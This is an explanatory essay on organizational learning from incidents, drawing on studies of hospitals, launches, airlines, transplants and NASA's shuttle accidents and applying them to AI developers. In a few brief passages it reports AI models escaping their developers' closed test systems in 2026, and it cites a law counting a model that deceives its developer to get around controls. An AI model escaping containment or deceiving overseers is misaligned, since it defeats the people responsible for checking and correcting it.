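# Do AI developers learn from their own incidents, or are they replaced by competitors?

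## What it means for a firm or an industry to learn from incidents

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers have accidents, as airlines and hospitals do. A model gives someone dangerous advice, leaks private data or, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, escapes the closed computer system in which its developer was testing it. An industry can become safer after such accidents in two ways. The developer can change how it works to make similar accidents less likely, or customers, investors and regulators can shift business to a more careful developer. In the second case, the industry becomes safer although nobody in it has learned anything. Neither may happen if the developer repairs the fault, keeps its customers and otherwise works much as before.

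Sociologists and economists have studied both routes for decades, nearly always in older industries, and they have never quite agreed on which matters more.

### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system or other hazardous operation causes harm or breaks a limit it should have stayed within. A restaurant has had an incident if its undercooked chicken makes diners ill, or if its refrigerator stays above the legal temperature all night, even if nobody falls ill as a result.

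A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, partly by luck. For example, a cook sends out raw chicken and notices the pink meat only after the diner returns it because the plate is cold. An event can be both an incident and a near miss. The night with the warm refrigerator was both if the food would have poisoned someone but the cook happened to throw it out for another reason.

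Official definitions are mostly narrower. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, now uses the definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Events that "could plausibly lead" to such harm, including near misses, are classed as AI hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events. The European Union's AI Act limits "serious incident" to realized harm. California's law on frontier models mostly does the same, but it also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises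 the risk of catastrophe.

These differences can change whether a developer appears to be improving. If a developer starts catching problems earlier, so that fewer failures reach the public and more end as near misses, a count of harms will fall, but a count that includes near misses may well rise in the same year.

Organizational learning is a lasting change in how an organization works that comes from its experience and alters its later results. A restaurant that has served undercooked chicken learns if it makes every cook use a thermometer, still does so after the cook responsible has left, and sends out fewer raw plates. The classic account, *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), describes organizations as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". Levitt and March count rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs as routines, and they stress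 that routines outlast the people who carry them out. A lesson that only one engineer remembers is lost when that engineer leaves. They define learning as a process, regardless of its results, so a restaurant that adopts a useless checklist after an outbreak has learned by their definition. The definition used here is stricter because it also requires later results to change, which is what matters for safety.

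A firm learns from others when it changes after another firm's failure, as when the restaurant next door hears about the outbreak and buys thermometers too. According to Levitt and March, a government agency or trade association can issue a rule, consultants and staff who change jobs can carry a practice from one firm to another, and schools and the trade press can spread it more widely. They also note that when firms copy a technical secret, the firm they copy loses its lead. A developer that has found a cheap way to prevent a type of failure may therefore have a commercial reason to keep it secret.

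Selection is a change in an industry's average that occurs because some firms grow, shrink, enter or close while each firm operates as before. For example, if diners leave a careless restaurant for a careful one, the average meal on that street becomes safer even though neither kitchen has changed.

### Repairing the fault and changing the practice

Most organizations respond to most failures by fixing them, which is easy to mistake for learning. The best close-up evidence comes from hospitals. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) analysed 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as a patient getting no medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were "problems", in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or late.

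One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and whoever was responsible for supplying linen never heard that the supply had failed. Nurses handled 93% of the problems this way, doing only what it took to continue with the patient. The remaining 7% overstates how often they tried to deal with a problem's cause, because Tucker and Edmondson counted any act that drew attention to a problem as such an attempt.

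The sample is small, and about a third of the hours come from one small community hospital. But the researchers chose the other eight hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so poor staff is unlikely to explain the result. The nurses' skill may even have contributed to it, because every successful workaround hid the obstacle from the people who could have removed it. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed working around obstacles said they felt gratified when they succeeded.

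The business theorist Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, drew a related line that cuts deeper. A thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees corrects errors without ever questioning the setting. Argyris calls this single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would be asking whether 68 is the right number. His example is a large newspaper whose top managers spent their energy competing with one another. They hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure this. A year after both were in place some errors had disappeared, and the harder ones were now camouflaged inside the new system. (This is a consultant's account of a client, and the consultant had predicted the outcome, so it illustrates the idea better than it proves it.)

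Addressing the cause of a problem, rather than just patching it, can still be single-loop learning. In one of the rare cases where a nurse did more than patch the problem, an inexperienced colleague from intensive care had left a specialized bed on the cancer ward, and the cancer nurse telephoned the colleague's manager so that it would not happen again. The call addressed the cause but was single-loop because it left the rule about beds unchanged.

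For an AI developer whose model escaped through an open network connection, closing the connection fixes only the immediate problem. Changing how staff build and check every test environment addresses the cause. Asking whether the company should run such tests on such a schedule at all would be double-loop learning. Only the first response is easy for an outsider to verify, and it is the least useful for predicting the next incident.

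### Do firms change, or does the industry replace them?

Levitt and March give the case for change. Organizations repeat routines that met their targets and drop routines that did not, and they search for better ones. The cleanest evidence is the learning curve, which T. P. Wright described in 1936 for aircraft production. If the first airframe takes $C_1$ in direct labour cost, the $n$th takes roughly

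$$C_n = C_1 n^{-a}$$

where $a$ is a constant. With $a = 0.32$, every doubling of the total number built cuts the cost of the next one by about a fifth. Researchers have since fitted the curve to many products, firms and countries, though the rate of learning varies a great deal.

The curve may not carry over to accidents, because a factory gets feedback from every airframe, whereas a serious accident may come once in a decade. Levitt and March say that there is too little experience to learn from when dangers are many and each is very unlikely, and that when a disaster does come, disputes over responsibility and liability confuse the lessons people draw from it. They also describe superstitious learning, in which an organization is confident it has learned but is wrong about the causes. A firm that has succeeded for years credits whatever it happened to be doing. And because organizations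 distinguish success from failure more sharply than they distinguish degrees of either, an event that ended without harm can easily pass for a success. Levitt and March still conclude, "Despite the problems, organizations learn."

Hannan and Freeman made the opposing case in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). They thought most theorists of the time had overrated adaptation, because they thought organizations were subject to strong inertia. This inertia comes from money sunk in plant and trained staff, managers who get partial information, departments that defend their budgets, and habits that everyone now regards as proper. If these pressures are strong enough, understanding change requires studying the whole population of organizations, as an ecologist studies a species, to see which ones survive.

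*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, a second article by Hannan and Freeman, published in 1984, explains where inertia comes from, and the explanation is awkward for anyone interested in safety. Customers and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability requires doing things the same way every day, so the organizations that survive are the ones that find it hard to change. A firm that does reorganize its core becomes less reliable during the change and, for a time, more likely to fail altogether. Inertia in this sense is relative, so a firm can be busy making changes and still be inert if its surroundings change faster.

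*New frontiers in strategic management of organizational change* contrasts two extreme positions: that firms adapt almost without friction, and that they can rarely change successfully. Hardly anyone needs to hold either view. Population ecologists themselves later gave more weight to change inside existing organizations, and Levitt and March asked readers to compare learning with its real alternatives, since selection is also error-prone. The remaining question is how much of an industry's change comes from firms adapting and how much from firms being replaced, and the answer can differ between industries.

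It is hard to say in advance how well AI developers will adapt. The theory links inertia with age, and most of these companies are young, which favours adaptation. But their models change every few months, so a company that takes a year to rebuild its safety practices could still be inert under Hannan and Freeman's 1984 definition, which compares an organization's speed of change with that of its environment. Levitt and March argue that organizations powerful enough to ignore competition will be less inclined to learn from experience and worse at it. This seems more worrying than inertia, because in such a market developers would learn poorly from incidents and competitors would not replace them.

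### Who the frontier developers are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for computing power, and treats the boundary as moving with the technology.

In December 2026, the American companies Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) make the strongest models available to the public. Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Grok) compete with them. Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), make the best models that anyone can download, and trail the leaders by some months. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a serious incident can involve a system that no customer has used.

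Researchers who study restaurants can watch hundreds close in a year, but there are only half a dozen AI developers to study, so one company's good or bad year can look like a trend.

### What each route would leave behind

Suppose two developers each have half the market. One has 1 incident per million tasks and the other has 5, so the industry average is 3. If the worse developer learns and gets down to 2.6, the average falls to 1.8. If neither learns but the better one grows to 80% of the market, the average also falls to 1.8. Distinguishing the two cases requires figures for each firm, and economists have a formula for dividing the total change between learning within firms and shifts in market share.

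If developers learn, incident rates should fall within the firms that survive. They should fall after incidents, stay down after the staff involved have moved on, and fall for related failures as well as exact repeats. Incidents have to be measured as a rate because a developer whose usage triples in a year can have more incidents and still be safer per task. A fall in the rate may still be luck, since firms attract attention after an unusually bad period, and a more ordinary one tends to follow even if the firm changes nothing.

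Incident counts are an unreliable measure of learning. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a failure that recurs, or one that reaches many people through many copies of a model, is one incident or many. They also cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer that installs better monitors will find more of its own failures, so its record will look worse in the year it improved.

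If selection is at work, firms with bad incident records should lose market share because of those records, while their own incident rates stay roughly the same. Customers also choose models for ability and price, so a developer that is more capable but more careless than its rivals may grow, in which case selection would favor the more careless developer.

A developer that expects to lose customers over an incident may change its practices before any of them leave. Its incident rate would then fall while its market share held steady, and an observer would credit learning alone, even though fear of losing business caused the learning. The failure of both learning and replacement is easier to recognize, because the same kind of incident recurs at a company that has lost no market share.

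## Learning from one's own failures

Researchers disagree about whether organizations learn from their own failures, and their conclusions mostly depend on their methods. Statistical studies of long records of accidents, rocket launches or operations tend to find that past failures make later ones rarer. Researchers who observe people at work, as Tucker and Edmondson did with hospital nurses, tend to find that organizations don't learn from their failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) argues that part of the disagreement comes from a fault in the usual statistical method, which finds learning even in random numbers. If that is right, some of the best evidence that firms learn is weaker than it looks.

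### What an organization needs in order to learn

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on individuals, teams and organizations, and groups the findings under opportunity, motivation and ability.

Opportunity means having information about failures and enough time to think about it. In Britain, for example, private fertility clinics could accept only patients with good prospects, while public clinics had to take everyone. The public clinics failed more often at first but then improved faster. Dahlin and colleagues attribute this to how much the public clinics learned from hard cases, though a clinic that starts out worse also has more room to improve.

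Motivation is the willingness to devote attention and money to preventing the next failure, and blame tends to destroy it. According to the review, the sociologist Charles Perrow reported that investigators had attributed 70% to 80% of industrial accidents to operator error, whereas a re-examination put the share at 30% to 40%. An employee who expects to be wrongly blamed has good reason to keep quiet. Bennett and Snyder quote a similar gap from Amy Edmondson, co-author of the nursing study. When she asked executives what share of their organizations' failures were truly blameworthy, they usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy.

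Ability is the skill to work out what went wrong and fix it. Israeli fighter crews develop it in a debriefing after every mission, where they compare what they thought had happened with film from the aircraft's cameras. The evidence for whole organizations is thinner. In a study of 16 clinics that adopted a new heart operation, some improved much faster than others after the same number of procedures. The researchers ruled out differences in opportunity and concluded that the remaining differences came from ability, so "ability" here covers anything the data don't explain.

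In an interview for Copenhagen Business School's *Learning from failure is harder than we think*, Dahlin said that the three conditions multiply: "If one of them is zero, learning is zero." An organization with excellent information and no wish to use it would then learn nothing. This is plausible, but studies have tested at most two of the conditions together. In their review, Dahlin and colleagues are more cautious and say it is unclear how, or even whether, all three combine.

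### When the outcome misleads

An error is a wrong action, such as driving a train over the speed limit, while a failure is a bad outcome, such as a crash. Either can happen without the other, though people usually assume that a good outcome means nobody made a mistake and a bad one means somebody did. Dahlin and colleagues call it a spurious success when a driver falls asleep and misses a signal but arrives safely because no other train is on the line. They call it a spurious failure when a surgeon does everything right and the patient still dies.

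Spurious successes are very common. One analysis in the review found that airline crews make at least one error in the cockpit every four minutes, and another found that nurses make about one every hour. Very few of these errors hurt anybody. There are almost no comparable figures for spurious failures.

Staff who make the same error many times without harm come to accept it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this at NASA and called it the normalization of deviance. After a failure that no error caused, investigators may mistake a good routine for an error and replace it with a worse one. Hospitals have many such failures because very sick patients often die whatever the staff do. Staff have to accept some of those deaths, and may come to accept deaths caused by errors as well.

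Dahlin and colleagues use this noise to explain why some industries improve so much faster than others. They report that over 25 years the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. They acknowledge that the hospital figure is a poor guide to the trend because definitions and measurement changed, but they still see little or no improvement in hospitals.

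Besides noise, railroads and hospitals also differ in outside oversight. Transport has bodies such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, and some regulators can fine or close a dangerous operator. Dahlin and colleagues warn that management researchers have mostly left these outsiders out of their models and so overestimate what firms learn by themselves. This warning applies to most of the positive findings below.

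### Rockets, airlines and railroads

Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches by companies and government programs in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. About one in eleven failed (426 in total), so launch organizations have far more failures to study than airlines do. The paper found that organizations learn more effectively from failures than from successes. According to a summary in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had lost rockets were less likely to lose later ones than those with no recorded failures.

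They also estimated how fast the lessons fade. In the usual form of such a model, the stock of knowledge $K$ shrinks by a constant proportion each year while new experience $n$ adds to it:

$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + n_t$$

After one year, organizations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would take almost six years to lose half of what they learned from a failure, and less than eight months to lose half of what they learned from a success. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), the researchers say they found little "significant organizational learning from success", but add that it may occur in other settings.

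Comparing organizations that have had launch failures with those that haven't is fair only after adjusting for total experience, because an organization with no failures on record has usually not launched much. Organizations that lose several rockets may also stop launching. If the least capable ones leave, the average record will improve even if none of the others gets better.

Airline accident rates have fallen substantially over the long run. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 3.8 in 1981–86, and Alaska Airlines went from 95.5 to 3.3. But aircraft, air traffic control and regulation all improved over the same decades. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tried to isolate the part of the improvement that came from each airline's own experience. They used US accident and incident records from 1983 to 1997, which gave them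 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year.

Their basic result supports learning, but the effect is tiny. Each extra accident or incident in an airline's previous three years was associated with about 0.04 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. They gave events from the most recent of those years full weight, events from the year before two thirds, and events from the earliest year one third, because this weighting fitted the data better than the alternatives they tried.

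What mattered more was the variety of causes. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the index

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. If every cause is of the same type, $H$ is zero, and four causes of four different types give 1.39. An airline one standard deviation higher in variety across its recent events had about 1.66 fewer later accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Once variety was in the model, the plain number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect.

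An airline executive gave them an example of how this might work. The airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics who were in a hurry forgot to put back covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Nothing obvious connects ice and oil. But the two accidents were so different that the airline dug deeper, and it found that its emphasis on leaving on time lay behind both. Two de-icing accidents would probably have led it to blame two pilots. (This is close to what Argyris meant by double-loop learning, because the airline ended up questioning a goal it had been pursuing.)

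It is hard to tell whether the variety of accidents or their number led to the improvement, because airlines with more accidents also tend to have more varied ones (the correlation in these data is 0.82). The benefit of variety also went mainly to specialist airlines, which fly only a few types of aircraft. The major carriers, which fly most of the passengers, did not improve with variety.

A 2007 study of railroads by Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin compared accident costs per mile with each company's past operations and past accidents. In the review she led, Dahlin and her colleagues write that companies with higher accident costs than their peers learned faster, but more from what had happened to other railroads than from their own accidents. Their explanation is that a company doing worse than its peers stops trusting its own methods and looks outside for better ones.

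### Nurses and surgeons

Tucker and Edmondson's nursing study offers direct evidence about behavior, which the accident statistics lack, but it is not quite evidence against Madsen and Desai. An organization could easily learn from its disasters while ignoring minor problems. Nobody investigates a missing set of bed linen, but a lost rocket stops the program until someone has explained the loss.

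Patient deaths are a better comparison. In 2013, KC, Staats and Gino studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who performed about 6,500 operations over ten years using a new, less invasive bypass technique. A surgeon's past successes were associated with fewer deaths among later patients, while the surgeon's own past failures were associated with more. Failures by colleagues at the same hospital were associated with fewer deaths, although the evidence for this was weak (significant only at the 10% level).

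The usual explanation, from psychology, is that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a hopeless case, so they see nothing to correct, but blame a colleague's failure on what the colleague did. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, a 2026 article by Fishbach, similarly argues that individuals in general learn less from failure than from success, though more than they learn passively, without trial and error.

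A simpler explanation is that some surgeons' patients became sicker over the years, or that the surgeons' own skills declined. Either change would lead a surgeon to accumulate failures and keep having them. The study adjusted for each patient's recorded risks and for constant differences between surgeons, but not for unrecorded changes in patients' health or surgeons' skill.

Francesca Gino is a coauthor of the paper. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes how a group of her coauthors started a project, Many Co-Authors, to help address concerns about her coauthored work. The project collects information about where the data came from in every article she coauthored, so this paper's inclusion implies nothing about it in particular.

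Even if surgeons do get worse after failures, hospitals might not. Colleagues may learn from a failure even when the surgeon does not, and the hospital can rewrite its procedures or replace the surgeon. Evidence about individuals therefore cannot show whether organizations learn from their failures.

### How random data can look like learning

Most of the statistical studies use some version of the same regression. For attempt number $t$, which might be a launch or an operation,

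$$\text{Failure}_t = \alpha + \beta_S S_{t-1} + \beta_F F_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $\text{Failure}_t$ is 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds, $S_{t-1}$ and $F_{t-1}$ are the numbers of successes and failures before that attempt, and $e_t$ is chance. A negative $\beta_F$ means each past failure is associated with a lower risk of failure on the current attempt, which researchers interpret as learning from failure.

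Bennett and Snyder ran this regression on placebo data. They generated series of 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes, so there was no learning to detect. In one series with six failures, the regression gave $\beta_F = -0.031$, statistically significant at the 5% level. Each failure appeared to cut the risk of the next by about 3 percentage points, three times the actual risk. The regression also gave a significant positive $\beta_S$, which would suggest that success leads to carelessness.

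They identify two causes. They call the first the induced slope. Suppose a company launches ten rockets and loses the fourth and the ninth, and the launches are grouped by how many failures came before them. Launches 1 to 4 had none, launches 5 to 9 had one, and launch 10 had two. Each complete group is a run of successes ending in a failure, because each failure starts a new group. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of past successes is highest, so a line relating failure to past successes within the group slopes upward. If the regression gives each group its own starting level, $\beta_S$ is a weighted average of these slopes, and it is positive however the company behaved.

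The negative $\beta_F$ follows from this. The risk is flat over the whole record while successes and failures both accumulate, so a negative effect of failures has to cancel the positive effect of successes. If 1% of attempts fail, there are 99 successes for every failure, and $\beta_F$ must be roughly $-99$ times $\beta_S$. The same arithmetic works for the transplant data below, where there were about 84 survivors for every death. Multiplying the placebo $\beta_S$ of 0.0040 by 84 gives 0.34, and the reported $\beta_F$ is $-0.35$.

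This is awkward for the literature, because "failure teaches and success makes you complacent" is the very pattern that random data produce.

The second cause is the unit root problem, which econometricians have known about since the 1970s. It affects the test of significance. Let $p$ be the average failure rate. After $t-1$ attempts a firm has had about $p(t-1)$ failures, give or take some luck, which we can call $z_{t-1}$. Then

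$$F_{t-1} = p(t-1) + z_{t-1}, \qquad S_{t-1} = (1-p)(t-1) - z_{t-1}$$

and the regression becomes

$$\text{Failure}_t = \alpha + [\beta_S(1-p) + \beta_F p](t-1) + (\beta_F - \beta_S)z_{t-1} + e_t$$

The term $z$ is a random walk, like a gambler's running total. Each result moves it up or down, and the effect of early luck never fades. Researchers normally call an estimate significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone should take it that far only 5% of the time. That threshold is not reliable when one of the variables is a random walk, and in the placebo data chance produced "significant" results far more often than that.

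More data does not fix the misleading test statistics, which stayed about as large when Bennett and Snyder made the random series longer. Replacing the count of successes with the total number of attempts, as some studies do, did not help either.

### The liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder then studied real operations, using a national database that records the date of every liver transplant in the United States since 1987 and the date of any death. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died on the same day or the next. The 99 centers that had opened in 1989 or later had done 41,704 transplants, of which 1.18% failed by this definition.

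The researchers first ran the regression on 1,000 datasets that kept the real centers and dates but assigned the deaths at random. Then they ran it on the real deaths. The table shows the estimated change in the probability of death for every 100 earlier deaths or survivals at the same center, controlling for patient characteristics.

| | Random deaths | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 earlier deaths | −0.349 | −0.176 |
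| Per 100 earlier survivals | +0.0040 | +0.0018 |

All four figures are significant at the 1% level. Taken at face value, the figure for real deaths means that each death at a center cut the risk for later patients by about 0.18 percentage points, or some 15% of the average risk. But the random deaths, from which no center could have learned anything, gave an effect twice as large, so the figure for real deaths is not strong evidence of learning on its own, though it could have been published as such.

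Bennett and Snyder say only that the real result could be learning, the statistical fault, or both. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that the centers got worse after deaths, because nobody has shown that the bias is the same size in real data as in random data.

Their alternative drops the count of successes and looks at failures only within a fixed number of recent attempts:

$$\text{Failure}_t = \alpha + \beta\sum_{x=1}^{n}\text{Failure}_{t-x} + e_t$$

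Because the window has a fixed length, the luck of earlier attempts drops out of it. On random data, this version correctly gave an average effect of zero. On simulated data with learning built in, where each failure among the last five attempts cut the risk by one percentage point, the method recovered that figure on average.

The transplant analysis used the shortest possible window, the one previous transplant, which allowed it to include all 154 centers and about 111,600 operations. After a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, against an average risk of about 1.1%. The estimate is imprecise and only just significant. With the window extended to the ten previous transplants, only the most recent death predicted the next patient's risk, and it still predicted a higher risk, whereas learning would lower it.

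### What the corrected test can miss

Bennett and Snyder present their results as a reason for caution and do not claim that organizations never learn from failure. They write that the controls in earlier studies may have reduced the problem. Their own test also has limits.

The study can detect only quick learning. The average gap between transplants at a center was just under nine days, so ten transplants cover about three months. A hospital could easily need longer to review a death, rewrite a procedure and retrain its teams. The regression also removes any improvement shared by all centers in the same year, so if a death at one center led to a new national guideline, the resulting improvement would not appear in the results.

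Another difficulty is that deaths will cluster if a center has a badly functioning team one month, or several patients who are sicker than their records suggest. That pushes the estimate up and can hide real learning. Bennett and Snyder adjusted for factors such as age and life support, but they had records only by center, so they couldn't tell whether the same surgeon did both operations.

Learning is hard to detect in transplant deaths. Many of these patients are close to death before the operation, so a large share of the failures are probably spurious in Dahlin's sense, whereas a rocket that explodes nearly always had something wrong with it. The absence of quick learning in transplant centers is therefore fairly weak evidence about launch companies.

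Of the earlier studies, the launch study is the most vulnerable to the critique, because it relies on cumulative counts of successes and failures. Its fading rates may reduce the problem, but 89% of each failure is still in the count after a year, so the count remains close to a running total. If the learning effect is partly an artifact of this counting, so are the estimated fading rates. Shuffling the 426 failures at random among the launches and rerunning the original model would test this. Bennett and Snyder left such replications outside their paper.

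Bennett and Snyder list the airline study as a similar case, which seems a little unfair. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, much like the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. They also reported that their results on variety did not change in fixed-effects models, which compare each airline only with itself. A bigger problem with their evidence is that an airline's own past events have such a small effect.

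The surgeon study also used cumulative counts, but it found that surgeons' own failures made their results worse and successes made them better. This is the reverse of the random pattern, so the flaw in the method cannot explain it, though changes in the surgeons' patients could.

A more recent study, described by Carnegie Mellon University, uses data on more than 300 California heart surgeons to model learning from failure as a result of opportunity, motivation and how able the surgeons feel, rather than to test whether people learn from failure or not. Bennett and Snyder suggest a similar approach for organizations. Researchers could, for example, compare hospitals that hold debriefings with hospitals that don't, and see whether recent failures are followed by more improvement at those that do. The regression would avoid both faults as long as it left out the count of successes, and the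 answer would be more useful to a manager than a general finding about whether organizations learn.

### How lessons fade

Even when a company learns from a failure, the lesson may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). As Dahlin and colleagues summarize it, a company that had recently recalled a product worked to prevent further recalls, but over time it turned its attention back to profits and other goals, and the effort declined. Such a company would alternate between prioritizing safety and prioritizing commercial goals, returning to safety after each serious error.

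Other studies also find that recent accidents have the strongest effect. This is consistent with the airline data, where three years of weighted experience predicted accidents better than the whole history did. An older accident may have less effect because organizations forget it, which is dangerous only if the hazard is still there. But equipment and practices also change, so its lessons may be less relevant.

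NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to a commentary from the University of Texas at Austin (2016), the agency then hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its safety procedures. But deadlines and the wish to avoid launch delays gradually regained importance, and managers again began to treat potential problems as acceptable. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart, killing all seven people on board. If lessons from failures fade at the rate Madsen and Desai estimated, about a seventh of a lesson is left after 17 years, the time between the two accidents.

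Dahlin and colleagues think that lessons survive when an organization builds them into its equipment, such as better brakes, or into its routines. Equipment seems more reliable, because NASA changed its routines after Challenger and the people who ran them still came under pressure to launch on time.

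## Learning from near misses and from other firms' failures

A firm in a fairly safe industry has very few accidents of its own to learn from, but it can also learn from its near misses, which are much more common, and from other firms' accidents. The firm can learn from both without suffering a loss itself, but that also makes them easy to ignore. People tend to take a near miss as a sign that things are under control, and another firm's failure as a sign that the other firm was badly run.

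### Two ways to read a near miss

When the space shuttle Columbia lifted off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return 16 days later. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and each time the crew returned safely.

An engineer could take those seven strikes as a warning that the tank keeps shedding foam, or as reassurance that the shuttle can take the blow. Both readings are partly right, because the risk to a launch is the product of two things:

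$$R = f \times q$$

Here $f$ is the share of launches on which foam strikes the shuttle, and $q$ is the chance that a strike destroys it. A harmless strike raises the estimate of $f$ and lowers the estimate of $q$.

Some invented starting figures show how this works out. Suppose NASA had expected a strike on one launch in 100, and thought $q$ was equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which averages 5.5%. After seven harmless strikes, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls from a half to about a third:

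$$\frac{0.9^7}{0.9^7 + 0.99^7} \approx 0.34$$

The average estimate of $q$ therefore drops to about 4%. But seven strikes in the 112 missions before Columbia's last raise the estimate of $f$ from 1% to about 6%, so the estimated risk per launch more than quadruples, from 0.055% to about 0.25%. Someone who noticed only that the shuttle had survived would rightly conclude that a single foam strike was less dangerous than they had feared, but would underestimate the risk to the next launch.

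### How people respond to a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people judge a near miss more like a success or a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated the project manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions led to success in one version, failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where luck prevented the failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly in the near-miss version as in the success version, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating in the failure version.

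Rewarding a manager for being lucky is unfair, and it also gives the manager no reason to change. The organization may then promote people for taking risks that happened to turn out well.

The second set of experiments tested how near misses affect later decisions. Participants directed a Mars rover day by day and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. Student participants played for payoffs. Everyone received the same data on failures, but in one experiment Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

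Driving on could be sensible, because if you don't know how strong the wheels are, a few safe drives are evidence that they are strong. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, and they distinguished how risky something feels from how likely a person thinks it is. People who knew of near misses felt less at risk, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a participant might still think the wheels were as likely to break as before and drive on anyway. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules.

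These participants made their decisions alone, on a screen, whereas a real project has engineers who can object and review boards that can delay a launch. So the experiments are good evidence of how people are inclined to react, but weaker evidence of how organizations act.

How a near miss is described also matters. A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this. After the diner sent back the raw chicken because the plate was cold, the restaurant's owner could tell staff that customers catch these things or that only the cold plate kept someone out of hospital.

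The second version may help less than the owner hopes. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace health specialists, summarizes the same research. People become much less careful when they hear that good precautions prevented an accident, while those who hear that only luck prevented it are about as careful as people who never heard of the near miss. This suggests that an alarming account only keeps a near miss from making people less careful, and that a firm has to do more than tell the story if it wants them to be more careful than before.

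### Making near misses easier to notice

*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a later paper by the same group of researchers, looked for remedies using a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. Staff reported more near misses when the organization's messages put more weight on safety (a stronger "safety climate") and when more was at stake in the project. Each condition raised reporting by itself, and the two also interacted.

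Important NASA missions may have reported more near misses because they had more of them, or more inspectors looking for them. The researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments that varied safety messages and stakes separately. Safety messages and higher stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success, which suggests that at least part of the difference at NASA came from how people saw the events.

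Recognizing a near miss is only the first step, because staff can file a report that nobody acts on. A rise in reports is weak evidence that the next mission will be safer. ScienceBlog quotes Peter Madsen, who also worked on the rocket launch study, as saying that managers have to back up their talk about safety, because employees are "very good at picking up the signals" about what managers really value. By that account, Columbia launched when NASA staff were reporting few near misses.

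### How a deviation becomes normal

A single near miss makes people a little less worried, and a series of them can lead to the normalization of deviance. Diane Vaughan described this process at NASA, with the shuttle Challenger as her main case.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings, but engineers found erosion after an early flight. They found an explanation that seemed reasonable and calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When the next damaged ring appeared, they compared it with the last one and with the new limit, rather than with the original design, which allowed no damage. After this had happened several times, engineers expected erosion. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed to seal, and Challenger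 was destroyed 73 seconds after launch.

Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked defensible next to the one before. In the popular account, managers under pressure knowingly broke the rules. Vaughan's account is more worrying for a safety department, because a compliance check would have found little wrong.

NASA responded to foam loss before the Columbia accident in much the same way. The tank was not supposed to shed foam, but it did, and after repeated safe returns NASA came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. The accident's investigators gave organizational causes as much weight as technical ones, partly at Vaughan's urging.

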